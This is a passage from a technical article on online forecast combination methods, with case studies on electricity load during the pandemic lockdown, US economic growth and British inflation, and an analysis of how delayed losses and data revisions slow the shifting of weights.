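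The entries are root mean squared errors in megawatts. The correction experts cut the error during the lockdown by more than half, but slow weights were probably not the main reason the seven models did poorly. Models trained before the pandemic tended to make the same error when demand dropped. As Wang and colleagues point out, a weighted average of forecasts that share an error has that error too, however quickly the weights change. The correction experts can forecast outside the range of the seven models, mainly because their regressions include a constant that can adjust for a sudden drop.

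Once the pool contained good experts, the weights moved quickly. When the lockdown began, MLpol shifted weight sharply to the experts with a memory under 100 days, even though it never discards old losses. Squared error helps to explain this. The combination of the seven models had about 13 times as much squared error on an average lockdown day as on an average day before the lockdown, so 441 ordinary days counted for roughly as much as 35 days of lockdown, as the lag formula also predicts.

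Before the lockdown, the best memory was about 1,000 days. It fell to 44 days during the lockdown and rose to over 3,000 days afterwards. Yet a single expert with a memory of about 714 days, chosen in hindsight, was only 5% worse than the full method over the whole period. The seven original models mattered mainly in quiet times. Leaving them out slightly improved the lockdown result but worsened the earlier one.

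Information from outside the load data helped here too. TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data, had an error of 2,944 during the lockdown with daily data updates but no information about the policy change. Its error fell to 1,133 when it also received an index of the strictness of the government's pandemic response. The full method's error was 1,086 without the index. Adding TabICL's index-based forecast to the pool reduced the full method's overall error from 656 to 621, and also including that forecast in the regressions reduced the error to 602.

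Wang and colleagues also found that the same method improved forecasts by less than 0.5% on two other data sets, where the original models made nearly identical errors.

### Economic growth

Macroeconomic forecasters have far fewer rounds to learn from. A quarterly series yields 40 rounds in ten years, so a lag that would be tolerable for a daily weather service can last decades here.

Ballarin and colleagues tested combination rules on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US economic growth over 48 quarters. Their experts are 1,000 echo state networks, which are neural networks whose random internal connections never change. Only the output layer is trained, and it stays fixed during the test. In one design, the networks differ only in their random connections. In another, they also differ in how long they retain past inputs and how strongly a penalty shrinks the output layer's coefficients.

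The table shows results for the most accurate type of network. Each entry is the mean squared error divided by that of a constant forecast equal to the average growth rate in the earlier data.

| Rule | Random connections only | Memory and penalty vary too |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.730 | 0.832 |
| Inverse of recent squared error | 0.727 | 0.802 |
| EWA, constant step size | 0.688 | 0.630 |
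| EWA, decreasing step size | 0.686 | 0.603 |
| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 |
| Follow the Leader | 0.587 | 0.465 |

The two best rules, AdaHedge and Follow the Leader, use every past loss. For comparison, a forecast based only on the previous quarter's growth scored 0.758. AdaHedge beat both equal weights and the recent-error rule in all 16 combinations of four network types and four designs.

This setting is close to ideal for a rule with a long memory because the networks don't change during the test, so a good one is likely to stay good. In the more varied designs, about a fifth of the networks also had a penalty so strong that their forecasts were close to zero. Equal weighting includes these networks in every round, while EWA only has to reduce their weights once.

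The recent-error rule uses inverse weights, as the National Blend does. Among 1,000 experts, such weights stay close to equal however short the memory is, so the rule is not a fair test of whether forgetting helps. A fair test would compare EWA with and without a discount.

Follow the Leader was worse than equal weights in two of the 16 cases, both with networks that differed in their penalties. In one of them, it scored 0.907, equal weights 0.741 and AdaHedge 0.588, so spreading the weight over several experts protected AdaHedge from a bad choice of leader. Economists have often found simple averages hard to beat, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. Ballarin and colleagues cite recent work by Elliott and Liao, who offer one explanation, that even the ideal weights may gain little over equal ones under realistic patterns of forecast errors.

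### Inflation

The ranking of the experts did change for British inflation. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, combine three forecasts of monthly consumer price inflation, made 1 to 24 months ahead. The first comes from a standard statistical model that uses only past inflation. The second comes from gradient-boosted trees that use 36 economic and financial series, and the third from the same kind of trees applied to the price changes of individual products, based on about 90,000 price quotes a month.

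Before 2020, the model based on past inflation beat the product-price forecast at every horizon. After 2020, the product-price forecast was better at almost every horizon, with the largest gains at long ones. Chen and colleagues combined the three forecasts using a version of Fixed Share that works when losses arrive late. The combination was about as accurate as the past-inflation model before 2020 and had a lower mean absolute error than that model at all 24 horizons afterwards. The weight on the product-price forecast was low before 2020, then rose and peaked in 2023.

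The lag formula shows why plain EWA would be a poor choice here. The evaluation runs from January 2007 to November 2024, with 156 months before 2020 and 59 from 2020 on. If the product-price forecast's monthly advantage over the past-inflation forecast from 2020 on were as large as its earlier disadvantage, their weights would become equal only at the end of 2032. For the weights to be equal by November 2024, the advantage would have to be about 2.6 times the earlier disadvantage. That is possible, since inflation was much more volatile after 2020 and errors were probably larger, but a forecaster could not have relied on it.

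Chen and colleagues chose the three experts with a test that looks for stretches of 6 to 12 months in which one forecast beats another at any horizon. The test covers 1,449 stretches and 24 horizons and adjusts for the number of comparisons. But it uses the same 215 months as the evaluation, so the decision to include product prices benefits from hindsight, even though the weights use only information available at the time. A forecaster in 2019 would have had little evidence for including product prices, and Fixed Share can't move weight to an expert outside the pool.

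Including product prices in the three-expert combination did not improve forecasts before 2020 but improved them significantly afterwards. So the extra expert and the faster weights neither helped nor did much harm in the quiet years.

### Losses that arrive late

The loss of a forecast made h rounds ahead is known only h rounds later. As Ballarin and colleagues note, the weights for a forecast made in round t can therefore use only the losses of forecasts made up to round t − h, and the standard regret guarantees would need a separate analysis.

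The effect on the lag is simple if the forecaster updates the weights whenever a loss arrives. Every loss still counts, but h − 1 rounds later than in the one-step case, so

lag = lag for one-step forecasts + (h − 1) rounds.

For plain EWA, this delay is often small compared with the one-step lag. If the one-step lag is 156 months, a 24-month horizon raises it to 179. For faster rules, the delay can be most of the total. Suppose Fixed Share combines three experts with a share rate of 0.01, and the new best expert gains 0.5 units of log-odds per month. The one-step lag is at most about 11 months, but at a 24-month horizon the lag is up to 34. A larger step size or share rate can shorten the one-step lag, but not the 23 months added by the horizon.

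The first 24-month inflation forecast that could use any loss from 2020 was for January 2022. The forecasts for the first 24 of the 59 months in the later period therefore used weights from before the change. This may be one reason the weight on product prices peaked as late as 2023. The advantage of product prices may also have grown during those years, and the timing of the peak alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

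One way to keep the standard guarantees is to run h copies of the rule, each handling every h-th round, so that a copy's previous loss arrives before it makes its next forecast. But each copy learns from only one loss in h. In the Fixed Share example, a copy would need about 11 of its own rounds to switch, which takes about 22 years at a 24-month horizon. A single set of weights updated with every loss switches much faster, though its guarantee is harder to prove.

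A forecaster could also use the experts' short-horizon errors as early evidence of their long-horizon skill, but this works only if the experts rank similarly at both horizons. For British inflation, the product-price forecast gained most at long horizons, so one-month errors might have been too weak a signal.

Weather forecasts have the same problem on a smaller scale. With one forecast a day, an 84-hour forecast adds about three days to the lag, which matters when an event lasts ten days. The algorithm Pfitzner and colleagues describe updates its weights with each observation before the next day's forecast. For lead times beyond 24 hours, the observation would arrive after that forecast is issued, so an operational version would react slightly more slowly.

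Published economic figures can also be revised. Suppose expert A forecasts growth of 2% and expert B forecasts 3%. If the first estimate is 2.4%, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, and A gains weight relative to B. If the statistical office later revises growth to 2.6%, the errors swap and B gains weight relative to A. In general, raising the outcome by r changes the difference between the two squared errors by 2r times the difference between the forecasts, so a revision has no effect on the weights when the experts agree.

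When data are revised, a program that stores cumulative losses can subtract each expert's old loss and add the new one. A program that stores only weights must multiply each weight by exp(−η × the change in that expert's loss). British inflation forecasts don't need this correction because the statistical office has not revised the consumer price index since 1996, but growth figures are revised.

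Kim and colleagues designed their 2026 method for outcomes that arrive late and may change afterwards. Its pool includes a fixed forecasting model that the combination can rely on while the evidence about the two correctors is late or provisional. However, weight can shift back to that model only as fast as the losses arrive.
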